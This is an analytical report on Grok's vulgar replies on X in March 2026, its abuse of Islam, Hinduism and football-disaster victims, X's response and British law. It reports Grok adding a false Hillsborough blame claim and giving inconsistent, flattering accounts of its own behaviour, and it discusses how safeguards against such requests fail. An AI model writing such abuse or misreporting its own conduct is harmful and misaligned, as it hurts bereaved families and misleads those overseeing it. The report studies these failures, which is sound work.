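Sky News analysed Grok's public replies and found that they swore about Islam and Hinduism and disparaged both religions in what Harris called "racist vitriol". Users had asked for "vulgar" comments. Sky did not reprint the posts, and Harris gives little more detail about them.

Sky's report is easy to believe after the events of July 2025, but Sky did not publish how many replies it examined or how many were abusive, so it is impossible to tell how common the abuse was. In the autumn of 2025, Grok was writing roughly 1.4 million replies a week in English. If it was still writing that many, Sky's wording could describe anywhere from ten abusive replies to ten thousand.

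Sky also did not explain how it chose the replies. A reporter could have searched X for "@grok" and "vulgar" and read the results. That would be a sensible way to find out whether Grok will write such things, but it can't show how often it does.

Harris describes a recent trend but doesn't date any of the posts about religion, which makes it hard to tell what set off the abuse. Some may have appeared before the roasts of Musk, Netanyahu and Starmer went viral, in which case those roasts can't have prompted them. Harris also doesn't quote any request that led to an attack on a religion. The users probably named Islam or Hinduism as the target, but they could have asked for a vulgar comment on a quarrel in a thread, and Grok brought religion into it.

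For comparison, *@GrokSet* states which data service supplied its threads, which threads it excludes, and which software scored Grok's replies for toxicity, obscenity, threats and insults. Its data end in October 2025, but someone could use the same methods for March 2026. A new count would miss anything X has since taken down, including the posts that Sky flagged.

The target of the replies is also uncertain. Harris wrote that they disparaged the religions, while Greenberg, working from the Sky report, wrote that they were directed at Muslims and Hindus. Hate speech means abuse of people, and someone can mock a doctrine crudely without abusing its believers. Harris's use of "racist" suggests that Greenberg's reading is right, since the word applies to abuse of people, but nobody can check this without the posts.

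Most of the coverage soon moved to football. The version of Harris's report that Sky Sports ran doesn't mention the religions, and *X investigating after 'offensive Grok posts'* (Vurley, 2026), a GB News article, has only one sentence about them. This is probably partly because Liverpool and Manchester United have press offices and had made complaints that reporters could write about, whereas Harris quotes no Muslim or Hindu organisation. The amount of coverage is therefore a poor guide to which kind of abuse was more common.

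### Hillsborough and Heysel

Some football supporters in Britain were mocking rival fans over deaths connected with their clubs decades before users asked Grok to do it. This mockery is called tragedy abuse. Sports Illustrated's *‘Sickening, Irresponsible’* describes chants in stadiums and graffiti on their walls, and reports that the managers of Liverpool and Manchester United jointly appealed for an end to the abuse in March 2023. Early in 2026 a Liverpool supporter received a three-year ban from matches for chanting about the deaths of two Leeds United fans.

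In a request that reporters quoted almost in full, a user asked Grok for a vulgar post about Liverpool, especially the club's fans, and added "don't forget about Hillsborough and heysel, don't hold back". Grok answered on the evening of Saturday 7 March, according to the British news site JOE (2026). It used slurs for the supporters, played on stereotypes about the city and blamed Liverpool fans for the Hillsborough disaster.

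The user chose the club, the two disasters and the tone, but didn't ask Grok to blame the fans for Hillsborough. Grok added that false accusation itself. Musk posted "Only Grok speaks the truth" on the same day.

A crush at Hillsborough stadium in Sheffield during an FA Cup semi-final on 15 April 1989 led to the deaths of 97 Liverpool supporters. Police initially blamed the supporters. The victims' families campaigned against that account for decades, and in 2012 the High Court quashed the original verdicts of accidental death. In April 2016 the jury at new inquests reached a conclusion of unlawful killing and found that supporters' behaviour had not contributed to the disaster.

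Greenberg writes that the police unlawfully killed the fans, which is more than an inquest can establish. The jury found serious failures by the police, but inquests do not convict anyone, and a criminal court acquitted the police match commander, David Duckenfield, of manslaughter in 2019. None of this shifts blame back to the supporters.

Sources give the number of dead as either 96 or 97, and both can be right. The 2016 jury considered 96 deaths. Andrew Devine, who suffered severe brain damage in the crush, died in July 2021, and a coroner ruled that he was the 97th victim of unlawful killing. Older sources therefore say 96. Reports from March 2026 generally say 97, sometimes alongside the 2016 findings, as if the jury had considered all 97 deaths.

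The Heysel disaster happened before the 1985 European Cup final in Brussels, when Liverpool fans charged at a section of the crowd that held many Juventus supporters. A wall collapsed and 39 people died. A Belgian court later convicted 14 Liverpool fans of manslaughter. When one insult mentions both Heysel and Hillsborough, a reader who vaguely remembers that Liverpool fans were to blame for something in the 1980s could easily conclude, wrongly, that they were to blame for Hillsborough.

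### Munich, Diogo Jota and Ibrox

In February 1958 a plane carrying the Manchester United team crashed while trying to take off from Munich, killing 23 people, eight of them players. According to TechRadar, a user asked for a vulgar attack on the club and Grok's answer referred to the crash, which suggests that Grok raised the subject. Sports Illustrated describes anonymous users who set out to offend fans of both clubs by having Grok refer to the clubs' tragedies. Neither publication quotes the request about United, so it is unclear whether the user or Grok brought up Munich.

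Diogo Jota, a Liverpool forward, died in a car crash with his brother André Silva in the summer of 2025, aged 28. Empire of the Kop (2026), a Liverpool fan site that relayed The Athletic's original report, says a user asked Grok for offensive content about the death and Grok supplied it. The content was offensive because it mocked a man who had died only eight months earlier. None of the reports alleges a factual error, and a more accurate model would not have helped.

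In the Ibrox disaster of 2 January 1971, 66 people died in a crush on a stairway as the crowd left a match between Rangers and Celtic at Rangers' stadium in Glasgow. In March 2026 an account with Celtic branding, which may have had no connection with the club, asked Grok to be vulgar about Rangers and told it "don't hold back". Grok blamed Rangers for the disaster. As Harris describes it, the request named Rangers but not Ibrox, so Grok may well have chosen to bring up the disaster.

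Greenberg groups Grok's reply about the Ibrox disaster with its factual errors. Harris calls the Hillsborough claim false but doesn't say that about Ibrox, and this caution is justified. In 1974 a Scottish court found Rangers at fault after a victim's widow sued the club. It is therefore defensible to blame the people who ran the stadium, but not the supporters who died there. Neither article gives enough of Grok's wording to tell which group it blamed.

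Celtic beat Rangers on penalties in the Scottish Cup that same Sunday. Fans of both clubs ran onto the field, and police made arrests. Greenberg mentions this while worrying about the effect of social media on an already tense rivalry. No evidence connects the trouble with Grok's reply, but fans have an obvious reason to want insults on a weekend when the two clubs play each other.

Users named the tragedy themselves in the Hillsborough and Jota cases, and possibly in the Munich case too. This affects how much they are to blame and what a safeguard would have to do. Blocking requests that combine "vulgar" with the name of a disaster would have stopped the Hillsborough request, but probably not the Ibrox one, because the disaster seems to have appeared only in Grok's answer.

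### Survivors and bereaved families

Ian Byrne, the Labour MP for Liverpool West Derby, was at Hillsborough in 1989. He told The Athletic that the posts would fill most fans "with horror and disgust" and asked how X and xAI could have allowed them. Inside World Football's *Grok’s offensive Man Utd and Liverpool posts condemned* reports that Byrne has worked with clubs and campaign groups to teach people about the disaster, and that he feared posts like these would undermine that work. He was also disturbed that a company with so much power to influence people was spreading "lies and smears".

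This complaint is stronger than one about bad taste. The victims' families had waited 27 years for the inquests to clear the supporters of blame, and Grok repeated the accusation from an account that people also use to check facts.

Charlotte Hennessy, whose father died at Hillsborough, said that one user who made such a request had targeted families before. If so, that request was part of a longer pattern of harassment, not a thoughtless joke. Grok wrote and published new material for that user. Other users may have asked for tragedy abuse because they had seen someone else do it or wanted to see whether Grok would comply.

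### The complaints and the removal of posts

Liverpool and Manchester United both complained to X. Reports differ on how quickly the posts came down:

- At 13:36 on Sunday 8 March, JOE reported that Liverpool was still asking X to remove them.
- At 14:40 Harris reported that X had deleted the posts that Sky News flagged, but that Liverpool was still trying to have the Hillsborough post removed.
- Vurley's article, last updated at 14:46, described the offensive posts as reportedly still visible.
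- Sports Illustrated wrote that X removed the posts later on Sunday.
- On Monday Inside World Football reported that some had gone and others remained.

These accounts are consistent if they refer to different posts. X seems to have removed the posts that clubs and journalists pointed out, while similar ones stayed up. The Hillsborough reply was apparently public from Saturday evening until at least early Sunday afternoon, which gave people more than half a day to take screenshots.

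On Monday Wifredo Fernández, X's head of global government affairs, told a committee of MPs that there had been "some unacceptable responses" and that X had "actioned those posts", according to Sky News' *Elon Musk's X grilled over 'appalling and offensive' Grok posts on Hillsborough* (2026). "Actioned" could mean that X deleted the posts or only made them harder to find. Rangers knew about the Ibrox reply, but neither Harris nor Greenberg reports a complaint from the club or says what happened to that post. Harris also doesn't specify whether the deleted posts included the abuse of Islam and Hinduism.

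### Grok's explanations of its own conduct

xAI had made no public statement when Vurley's article appeared. Grok, however, went on replying to users who objected, and its replies didn't agree with one another.

In the reply that attributed the posts to users' requests, Grok also wrote that it follows prompts "without added censorship" and denied any "initiation of harm". Elsewhere it wrote that it would refuse such requests. These descriptions can't both be accurate unless xAI changed the system between the two replies.

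In another thread, Grok argued that the abuse of Liverpool supporters was not hate speech under British law because "Football club fans aren't protected". A user then pointed out that fans had been prosecuted for tragedy chanting, and Grok answered that its post was exaggerated "football banter" in a "different context". Supporting a club is not a protected characteristic, but the prosecutions show that tragedy abuse can be a crime without being hate speech. Grok's argument also does not apply to the other posts that Sky found, because the same reply lists race and religion as protected characteristics.

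These replies, like Grok's earlier remarks about itself, are not confessions or statements of policy, because they tend to depend on the question. Grok tends to answer an angry question about the law with a legal defence, and may well answer a question about whether it has standards with a promise to refuse.

In January 2026, Reuters, CNBC and other outlets ran headlines saying that Grok had apologised for posting a sexualised image of two young girls. Grok had written the apology because a user asked it for a "heartfelt apology note". Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) pointed out that another user had asked for "a defiant non-apology", and Grok wrote that too, advising people who were upset to log off. Grok signed both texts, but neither shows what xAI thought about the image or whether the company was fixing anything.

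*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how well 12 language models predicted their own behavior in nine sets of tests. One set recorded how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user pushed back, in each of many exam subjects. Llama-3.3-70B wrongly predicted that it would never do so in any subject.

Across all the tests, the correlation between the models' predictions and their behaviour was 0.04, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. It rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test questions. Asking them the same thing about "capable AI agents in general" worked at least as well, with a correlation of 0.28. The predictions therefore seem to have reflected a rough picture of how AI assistants behave and very little information about the particular model. They were also biased in the models' favour, with rates of harmful behaviour about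 15 percentage points lower for the models themselves than for AI agents in general.

Grok's claim that it would refuse abusive requests is this kind of prediction, and it wrongly makes Grok look better. Blandfort and Pawar did not test the Grok account on X, and they studied models' predictions, not their explanations of past behavior. Still, their results give no reason to trust Grok's claim over the posts it had written.

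In its "without added censorship" reply, Grok also said that X had removed the posts after complaints, but Inside World Football found that some were still visible. If the hate speech ban that xAI announced in July 2025 was still in place, Grok was wrong to say that nothing was holding it back, though the ban evidently didn't stop these posts.

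## Why the same kind of request produced hate speech

The dates of the coverage don't establish whether users watched Grok swear at Musk, Netanyahu and Starmer before trying the same request on Islam, Hinduism and the dead of Hillsborough. Reports of the political roasts and of the racist posts appeared about a day apart, and their dates show only when journalists noticed the replies. Nobody seems to have published a dated collection of the replies, and the Hillsborough reply is the only abusive one with a fairly precise time in the coverage. Reuters could not immediately verify the video that accompanied Sky's report of the racist posts.

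Harris treats the abuse of religions as part of the trend for vulgar comments, and doesn't say that it followed the political roasts. Social Media Today, a trade news site, also describes users asking for roasts of "certain people or groups". Both accounts fit a single trend that people used for several purposes at once.

The times of the posts could show whether the roasts led to the hate speech. If the roasts came first and inspired the vulgar requests about religions, those requests should be rare until the roasts spread, and many of the people who made them should have liked, reposted or answered a roast beforehand. If the two uses began together, both should appear from the first day. X has the data, but until somebody checks it, the claim that the roasts led to the hate speech is a guess. There is much better documentation that similar requests produced both.

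Users were also sending Grok abusive requests well before March 2026. Bobek and colleagues classified 0.4% of their spring 2025 sample, about 680 requests, as harassment. By that autumn Grok was writing roughly 314,000 replies a day, so the same share would have meant more than a thousand abusive requests daily. Some of what Sky found in March could therefore have been going on for months before a reporter searched for it.

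Four explanations have some support. Grok may have obeyed any request for vulgarity, whatever the target. Its public replies may have shown people a request that worked and given them a reason to try a more shocking version. Musk's approval may have led people to think this use was welcome, and a few users may simply have wanted to cause harm. All four could be true, but only the first would explain why Grok answered as it did, while the others are about why people made the requests.

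### Obedience to the word "vulgar"

Users asked for vulgarity about politicians, religions and football clubs, and Grok supplied it in each case. Vulgarity is a matter of style, so a model with good safeguards would check separately whether the content was acceptable. Grok seems to have treated the request for a vulgar style as permission for the content too.

Grok had done something similar in 2025. *@GrokSet* used Detoxify, a program that scores abusive language, to check Grok's replies from March to October of that year. Detoxify flagged 366 replies, about 0.09% of the total, and three people read them all. Grok had rarely become toxic without prompting. It had usually been playing a character at a user's request or copying a hostile user's tone, which is close to xAI's explanation of the July 2025 posts. Much of the flagged material attacked nobody. In one example, a user asked Grok to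 translate a sympathetic post about heavy rains in Nepal and add curse words.

Detoxify found no "identity attacks", its category for abuse of people over characteristics such as religion. Grok must have written some in those months, because they include July, when it made antisemitic posts. X had removed many of those posts, and the researchers could collect only what was still online, so they treat 0.09% as a lower bound.

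Grok probably learned the hateful content in training. In July 2025, Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told the fact-checking site PolitiFact that xAI had partly trained Grok on posts from X, where misinformation is common. Musk had also asked X users for "divisive facts" to use in training, and some replied with falsehoods. Any large collection of posts about English football is likely to contain the old lie about Hillsborough, and a request for the most offensive thing to say about Liverpool makes a model more likely to repeat it.

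The weakness of this explanation is that refusals are less likely to be reported. A person who gets a polite refusal has nothing to show off, and Sky was looking for offensive answers. Harris did see vulgar requests that got no reply. None of the reports covers how Grok responded to the same request about Christianity or Judaism, so it may have abused every religion equally, or xAI may have protected some groups better than others after July 2025. In autumn 2025, Mei and colleagues saw users complain that X was censoring Grok because Grok would not entertain certain views, many of them related to antisemitism. Grok was therefore resisting some requests a few months before the vulgar roasts.

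Unhinged mode, which Social Media Today blames, can't explain the public replies because Grok's account on X doesn't offer that mode.

### Why jokes tend toward abuse

A request for a joke may push a model toward abuse even if the user doesn't ask it to be rude. In *Engagement Undermines Safety*, Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) gave six openly available models the first halves of 10,000 jokes from Reddit and had them write the punchlines. They chose jokes that relied on a stereotype but whose first halves contained none. The models wrote punchlines first with a plain instruction to be funny and then in the style of 50 famous comedians, about 15 million in total.

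With the plain instruction, automatic classifiers labeled 54.9% of the jokes stereotypical and 70.9% toxic. The comedian personas raised these figures to 59.1% and 75.8%. The researchers also used a general-purpose language model to rate toxicity, which gave much lower rates but a similar increase, from 34.6% to 39.3%. The toxicity rates from the two methods differ so much that only the increase deserves much weight.

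The judge also rated the harmful jokes as funnier. It labeled 80.9% of the strongly stereotypical jokes "hilarious", compared with 68.7% of those without a stereotype. A company that used ratings like these to train a funnier chatbot would be rewarding stereotypes, even if it didn't intend to.

Telling the models not to be offensive helped only a little. The share of stereotypical jokes fell from 60.9% to 51.6% in one model and from 60.9% to 43.9% in another. Toxicity fell by two points or less in both.

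Weak evidence suggests that people share the preference. Among satirical headlines written by GPT-4, 20.5% of those that human readers found funny contained stereotypes, compared with 9.1% of those they didn't. The percentages imply fewer than a hundred headlines for each model. The language model that checked them also labeled more than 80% of the original, serious headlines as toxic, so its toxicity scores for this part of the study are nearly useless.

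Dogra and colleagues didn't test Grok, and they used openings from stereotypical jokes, which invite stereotypical endings. The users in March 2026 also asked for obscenity outright. The study is most useful for explaining the content they didn't ask for, such as the false blame for Hillsborough and, apparently, the mention of Ibrox. A model generating shocking material about a football club will tend to use the most shocking thing associated with it, which for several British clubs is a disaster.

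Results for Chinese chatbots suggest that this sort of obedience is not inevitable. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) changed only the character a model had to play, keeping the wording of the request and the social group it concerned the same, and measured the ratio of the toxicity of these answers to that of the model's ordinary answers. Playing a dictator made Qwen and DeepSeek much more toxic, but Hunyuan barely changed. Ernie had high ratios with every kind of character, mainly because its ordinary answers were almost never toxic, so even a small rise produced a high ratio.

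### The same request with three targets

Suppose a user asks for an extremely vulgar roast, and only the name of the target changes.

A safeguard has to check whether the target is a public figure whom people may mock for how they use power. A prime minister is one, so swearing and ridicule are acceptable. The safeguard still has to check the reply for false accusations, such as an invented bribe.

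If the target is a religion, the safeguard has to separate its ideas and institutions from its members. A crude joke about a doctrine or a wealthy clergy can be satire, but obscenities about what Muslims or Hindus are like are abuse of a protected group. The distinction is harder to keep in a roast, because comedians roast someone's looks, habits and family. A doctrine has none of these, so a model that follows the form will end up insulting the believers instead.

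A check for protected groups does not catch abuse about people who died in a football disaster. The safeguard must also identify the targets as real victims with living relatives. Catching false accusations, such as the claim that Liverpool supporters caused the Hillsborough deaths, requires enough historical knowledge to tell that they are false.

Grok's reply about Diogo Jota may have invented a crime as well as mocking a death. A summary that the aggregator Ground News attached to Harris's article describes a widely seen post in which Grok accused Jota of murdering his brother, who died in the crash with him. Most of the coverage leaves this accusation out.

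A company could try to prevent all this by blocking the word "vulgar", or it could have a model judge the target named in the request. Both go wrong, in different places:

| Target of the request | Blocking the word "vulgar" | Judging only the named target |
|---|---|---|
| A prime minister | Blocks political satire | Allows satire, but also an invented crime |
| A religion | Allows the same abuse if the user words the request differently | May block a believer's joke about her own religion |
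| A football club | Blocks harmless teasing | Allows the request and misses a disaster that Grok itself brings up |
| The dead of a disaster | Allows the same abuse if the user words the request differently | May block a serious question about who was to blame |

A word block would also stop somebody asking about Vulgar Latin. A company can install one in minutes, so it is a reasonable emergency measure for a weekend when people are mocking the dead. It is a poor permanent rule because it restricts a style without restricting the content.

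Judging the target is better, but the Ibrox reply shows why a company also needs to check the finished text before posting it. Such a check costs money and adds a few seconds, but the delay would hardly matter because users in 2025 were typically already waiting more than two minutes for an answer.

### Grok and other chatbots

In January 2026 Grok finished last among six chatbots in a test by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) describes more than 25,000 chats from August to October 2025, on 37 topics within anti-Jewish bias, anti-Zionist bias and extremism. The researchers used survey questions, open-ended requests, longer conversations, documents to summarize and images to interpret, and both people and AI models graded the answers. They tried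 to imitate ordinary users rather than people deliberately causing trouble.

Particle.news' *ADL Index Ranks Claude Best at Countering Antisemitism* lists the scores out of 100: Claude 80, ChatGPT 57, DeepSeek 50, Gemini 49, Llama 31 and Grok 21. Tom's Guide reports that Grok was particularly weak at tracking context over several turns and at analyzing harmful images and documents. The first weakness is more relevant here because a thread on X has several turns and usually involves several people.

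Every model had gaps, and some resemble what happened in March. Kelley, an ADL researcher, told the Jewish news agency JNS that researchers had given models a magazine cover blaming Zionists for the attacks of 11 September 2001 and asked for talking points to support the claim. Many models wrote them without evaluating the content, much as Grok did with the roasts. Kelley thinks one reason is that AI companies concentrate on catastrophic harms, such as bomb-making instructions.

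But ADL's test measured how well a model recognizes and rebuts hateful ideas, which is a different skill from refusing to write an obscene joke. Grok's score of 21 doesn't mean that 79% of its answers were hateful. The test didn't specifically cover abuse of Muslims or Hindus, and one of its three subject areas was anti-Zionism, where people disagree about what counts as bias. Testing ended more than four months before the roasts.

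Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, criticized Grok in the same month for inappropriate responses to "edgy" or "offensive" messages, even in its Kids Mode. So two organizations with different interests had found Grok weak in this area before March. But nobody appears to have published a test of the March 2026 requests on Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Those chatbots may also have produced hate speech in private chats, where few people would have noticed.

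### Copying and escalation

Two of the requests that reporters quoted, one about Liverpool and one about Rangers, include the phrase "don't hold back" and date from about the same weekend. One user may have copied the other, but the phrase is so common that they could easily have come up with it separately.

People on X see each other's exchanges with Grok. In almost half of the interactions Mei and colleagues collected, someone tagged Grok deep in a thread, and some of these threads already contained other exchanges with it. Creative requests, which made up 12.4% of the total, were more common when the user opened a new thread. Someone who opens a thread this way presumably wants an audience, since there is no earlier post for Grok to explain or check.

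The evidence on rewards is mixed. *@GrokSet* compared Grok's replies with human replies in the same conversations and found that Grok's got 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer answers. X users quoted Grok slightly more often, an average of 0.68 times per post compared with 0.55 for people, but the margins of error overlap. None of these figures is about roasts, which might do much better.

Bobek and colleagues found that 76.8% of the people in their sample had asked Grok something only once. Many people trying out a craze would produce this pattern, but so would random sampling, because it catches only some of each person's requests.

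Escalation is a stronger claim than copying, because it requires that later requests were harsher than earlier ones and that the harsher answers spread further. The football posts don't need that explanation, since supporters were already mocking their rivals over Hillsborough and Munich and only had to learn that Grok would write such mockery on request. Still, it is plausible that a fifth roast of Starmer would get less attention than the first, and that people would look for a target nobody had tried.

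### Musk's encouragement

Ars Technica's *Musk loves Grok’s “roasts.” Swiss official sues in attempt to neuter them* says that Musk had encouraged users to request such roasts since Grok's launch, and that his own requests for vulgar roasts and bikini pictures attracted millions of views. Users who copied him had little reason to expect Grok to refuse, let alone X to suspend them.

Promotion by xAI seems to bring in requests. On 27 August 2025 Grok's account posted a marketing video that got more than 78 million views, and Mei and colleagues recorded a sharp rise in posts tagging Grok from that day until 1 September, though they say they can't be certain of the cause. Musk's posts about Grok's pictures at the end of December coincided with a much larger surge. Either increase could be a coincidence, but together they make it more likely that attention from Musk or xAI changes what people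 ask for.

The timing fits the vulgar roasts less well. Musk gave his recipe on Joe Rogan's podcast in October 2025, but news reports of the craze didn't begin until March. The coverage doesn't quote anyone who said they got the idea from him. The exact times of the Musk requests that Ars Technica mentions would help, because a surge within hours of one of them would be much better evidence than the podcast.

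Musk had recommended a filthy joke about a guest at a party, which is different from approving abuse of Muslims. But he had said in 2024 that Grok should fulfill any legal request, and he had never publicly distinguished between people and religions as targets. Users could have taken his encouragement further than he intended.

### Users who wanted to cause harm

Some of these users probably meant to hurt people. Charlotte Hennessy recognized one of them as someone who had targeted bereaved families before, and anyone who asks for jokes about the Hillsborough disaster by name knows what the jokes will be about.

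Intent is hard to measure from the requests alone. Bobek and colleagues had a language model give each request a single label, so a cruel joke had to count as either humor or harassment. Their examples of harassment include "How can you be this dumb?", which is an insult but not hate speech. A few labeling mistakes also make a large difference in a category as small as 0.4%.

Some users may have had other motives. A Swiss user who requested a vulgar roast of a politician later called it a "technical exercise", according to Ars Technica. That explanation may be self-serving, since it came after a complaint, but people have long tested chatbots to see what they will refuse.

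Grok made the abuse easier to produce, although the malicious users could have typed it themselves and some had. In the Hillsborough case, it also added a false accusation that went further than the request, which the user's malice doesn't explain. Safeguards exist largely to stop malicious users, so the presence of such users is a poor excuse for xAI's failure to build better ones.

### Did the roasts bring in users?

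xAI would have had a commercial reason to tolerate the roasts if they attracted people. Ars Technica says that "recent data" showed Grok's user base doubling after the vulgar roasts went viral. It doesn't name the source, and no published figure seems to match the claim.

Several things about Grok did roughly double, but at the wrong time or in the wrong place:

- SQ Magazine, a website that compiles statistics, says that monthly users "more than doubled" from about 35 million in mid-2025 to 64 million by early 2026. That is actually an increase of 83%, and most or all of it came before the roasts.
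- Daily downloads of the app went from around 500,000 in late December to nearly a million in early January, according to the newsletter Big Technology. This was during the craze for undressing people in photographs.
- The share of sessions on X that led straight to a session in the Grok app doubled between December and the spring, according to Apptopia's *SpaceX IPO deep dive on Grok and X*. It was still under 1%.

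*SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* gives the largest published figure, taken from SpaceX's stock market filing: 117 million people were using Grok's AI features each month at the end of March, out of about 550 million monthly users of Grok and X combined. Similarweb, which estimates traffic to apps and websites, had put Grok's monthly users at just over 60 million in January, according to Aigazine. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because SpaceX's own count includes people who use Grok inside X and Similarweb's is an outside estimate, so they don't establish that the user base nearly doubled between January and March. SpaceX first filed confidentially, on 1 April, so Ars Technica may not have had access to its number.

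Apptopia, which estimates app use, reports rapid growth for the first quarter of 2026. Downloads in the United States rose 29% from the previous quarter, and daily use worldwide rose 56%. But these quarterly figures don't show how much of the growth came in March rather than January, when the scandal over Grok's pictures was at its height. Aigazine's monthly figures from Similarweb show that much of the growth had happened by the end of January. The number of users rose 29% that month, and downloads rose from about 11 million to 16 million.

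Grok doesn't appear to have had a lasting boom afterward. Another company, AppMagic, estimates that its monthly downloads fell nearly 60%, from more than 20 million in January to 8.3 million in April. Sensor Tower's estimate for March, the month of the roasts, is only about 6 million, according to SQ Magazine. The companies evidently count differently, since AppMagic's April figure is higher than Sensor Tower's for March, but neither set of estimates shows a surge. Visits to Grok's website were also lower in May (244.9 million, according to Panto) than in January (314 million, according to SQ Magazine).

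A more basic problem with all these app and website figures is that people requested the roasts on X, which they could do without downloading anything. Apptopia found that the share of the Grok app's users who also used X had fallen from 63% to 46% over three quarters, so the app increasingly served people who didn't use X. A daily count of posts tagging Grok would be far more informative. Mei and colleagues collected one for the autumn of 2025, but nobody seems to have published one for March 2026.

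The roasts could have tempted xAI even without bringing in many new users, because companies act on the growth they expect. X's head of product had boasted of record engagement in January, during the scandal over the pictures. But very few users paid. Chowdhry, in *SpaceX*, puts the number of subscribers to the premium SuperGrok plans at about 1.9 million, and someone who tags Grok once for a free insult doesn't add to that number. SpaceX was also preparing to sell shares to the public. It warned in its filing that Grok's more explicit features could bring "regulatory scrutiny, enforcement actions, litigation", according to MLex, a news service on regulation. The company therefore had financial reasons both to tolerate the abuse and to stop it.

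## X's investigation and the British response from 8 March 2026

X said in March that its engineers were investigating the posts. Neither X nor xAI appears to have published any findings since, and Ofcom did not mention the posts in its main statements about X up to October 2026. British law covers a chatbot's public replies, but it is unclear how many of these were illegal.

### How the investigation became known

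The first report of X's investigation was a video posted on Sky News's X account on Sunday 8 March. In it, Harris said that X and its safety teams were urgently investigating Grok's role in the posts, according to Reuters. Harris's written article that afternoon doesn't mention an investigation. It says only that the posts Sky flagged were gone and that nobody had announced new protections.

Reuters repeated the video's claim without confirmation from X or xAI. Gülen (2026) wrote the next day, in *UK government warns X after Grok generates racist football posts*, that Reuters had "confirmed the report", but it had not. Most of the first day's coverage therefore seems to have relied on a single news organization.

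X's investigation was internal, and the company doesn't have to publish the results. Ofcom's separate formal investigation of X began on 12 January, over Grok's sexualized images.

### What X told MPs

Confirmation came on Monday 9 March, more or less by chance, when the Foreign Affairs Committee questioned X, Meta and TikTok about foreign disinformation. The committee had struggled to reach anyone at X, and its chair, Emily Thornberry, complained that one contact sounded like a bot. X eventually sent Wifredo Fernández, who works on government affairs from the United States.

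Sky shortened Fernández's answer slightly. In the Foreign Affairs Committee's transcript, *Oral evidence* (2026), he acknowledges "some unacceptable generated responses" and says that X "actioned those posts in accordance with our policies". He added that engineers were investigating to make sure it did not happen again. He was describing enforcement of X's own rules and did not concede that any post was illegal.

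Thornberry had asked only about Hillsborough, and she then went straight on to the National Security Act. Nobody asked how many posts X had acted on, whether they included the abuse of Islam and Hinduism, or what the engineers had found so far. Sky News also quotes Fernández as saying "We agree that it was unacceptable", but in the transcript that remark is about January's images.

Fernández appeared before MPs again two weeks later. None of the 125 questions in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) is about the vulgar requests. Members asked about images in which Grok had undressed people and about advice it had given on stalking an ex-partner. They also asked who decides X's policies, and Fernández agreed that Musk was directly involved, "as any leader of a company would be".

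The committee asked for more detail on Grok's safeguards against violence toward women and girls. Fernández (2026) replied on 24 April in *Follow-ups from March Committee hearing*, but his letter gives no outcome for the March investigation.

Fernández writes in the letter that posts by "xAI's @Grok account" must follow the same X rules as everyone else's, including the rule against attacking people for protected characteristics. Penalties can include suspension. The letter also lists visibility limits and warning labels among X's enforcement measures, so "actioned" need not mean "deleted". X evidently did not suspend Grok for long, if at all, because the account was answering another vulgar request on 10 March.

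Fernández also describes the safeguards xAI says it has built: models trained to decline harmful requests, system prompts with a basic refusal policy, and filters on requests and answers in "certain risk categories". The refusal policy covers requests that show an intent to cause serious harm. A request for filthy banter about Liverpool doesn't obviously show that intent, even when the answer will hurt people. The letter doesn't name the filters' categories, so it is unclear whether they include religious abuse or mockery of the dead. Fernández introduces this account with the words "X understands", as if xAI were a distant supplier, although SpaceX owned both companies.

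### Did Grok's behavior change?

Harris's unanswered requests are the only sign of a quick change. Harris says only that "some" went unanswered, and Grok ordinarily left about 38% of the posts that tagged it unanswered. Even without a block, we would expect it to ignore about four of every ten vulgar requests. If the requests were independent, it would ignore ten in a row by chance only about once in 16,000 tries.

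However, better evidence shows that X and xAI had not blocked vulgar roasts in general, at least not in German. On 10 March, two days after Sky's report and a day after Fernández spoke to MPs, Grok answered a German-language request for a roast of the Swiss finance minister. X and xAI could still have blocked the English word, or added a check for religions and disasters that let roasts of politicians through.

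Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2026) says that its researchers were studying X, and Grok on X, in February and March, using accounts that Ofcom managed. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, describes this as a "behavioural audit" within the January investigation. The researchers may therefore have collected data on Grok during the week of the craze, though they were presumably looking for sexual images. Ofcom doesn't appear to have published the results.

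### When a bot's post counts

The Online Safety Act 2023 regulates search services, services that publish pornography, and services where users can encounter each other's content, but not chatbots as such. In an update of 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Act doesn't cover a chatbot if people can talk only to the chatbot, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it can't produce pornography.

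The same insult can therefore have a different legal position depending on where Grok writes it:

- In a private chat, if Grok writes without searching the internet, the Act's duties on illegal content don't apply.
- If Grok finds the material through a web search, those duties may apply, because it may be search content.
- If the user copies the insult into a post on X, it is user-generated content, like anything else the user posts.
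- If Grok's account posts it as a public reply, it is probably user-generated content too.

The "probably" is needed because, under section 55 of the Act, a bot can count as a user only if neither the company providing the service nor anyone acting on its behalf controls it. The provider is X Internet Unlimited Company, whereas Fernández attributes the account to xAI in the letter. A lawyer could argue that sister companies under one owner are not separate for this purpose. But the Act also covers content that a user generates with an automated tool, which fairly describes tagging Grok. The government says that chatbots which let users share content are covered, and Ofcom's January case includes images that Grok's account shared on X. No court appears to have ruled on this question.

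The next question is whether the post is illegal. Good Law Project, a campaign group that has been examining X's compliance, set out the test in a letter to Ofcom. A vile post is illegal only if it amounts to a relevant offence. The most serious offences, listed in three schedules to the Act, are called "priority" offences.

Many offences depend on intent, which is hard to assess when a language model wrote the words. In that case, section 192 directs the platform to consider the state of mind of whoever it may assume controls the bot. For Grok, that would most naturally be xAI, but if anyone had a malicious purpose, it was usually the user who typed the request.

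### The posts about religions

Four offences in the Public Order Act 1986 matter most in England and Wales, and all four are priority offences. (Scotland has a separate hate crime law.)

| Offence | Kind of words | What else a prosecutor must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Stirring up racial hatred | Threatening, abusive or insulting | Intent to stir up hatred, or that hatred was likely in the circumstances |
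| Stirring up religious hatred | Threatening only | Intent to stir up hatred |
| Intentional harassment, alarm or distress | Threatening, abusive or insulting | Intent to cause harassment, alarm or distress, and that somebody suffered it |
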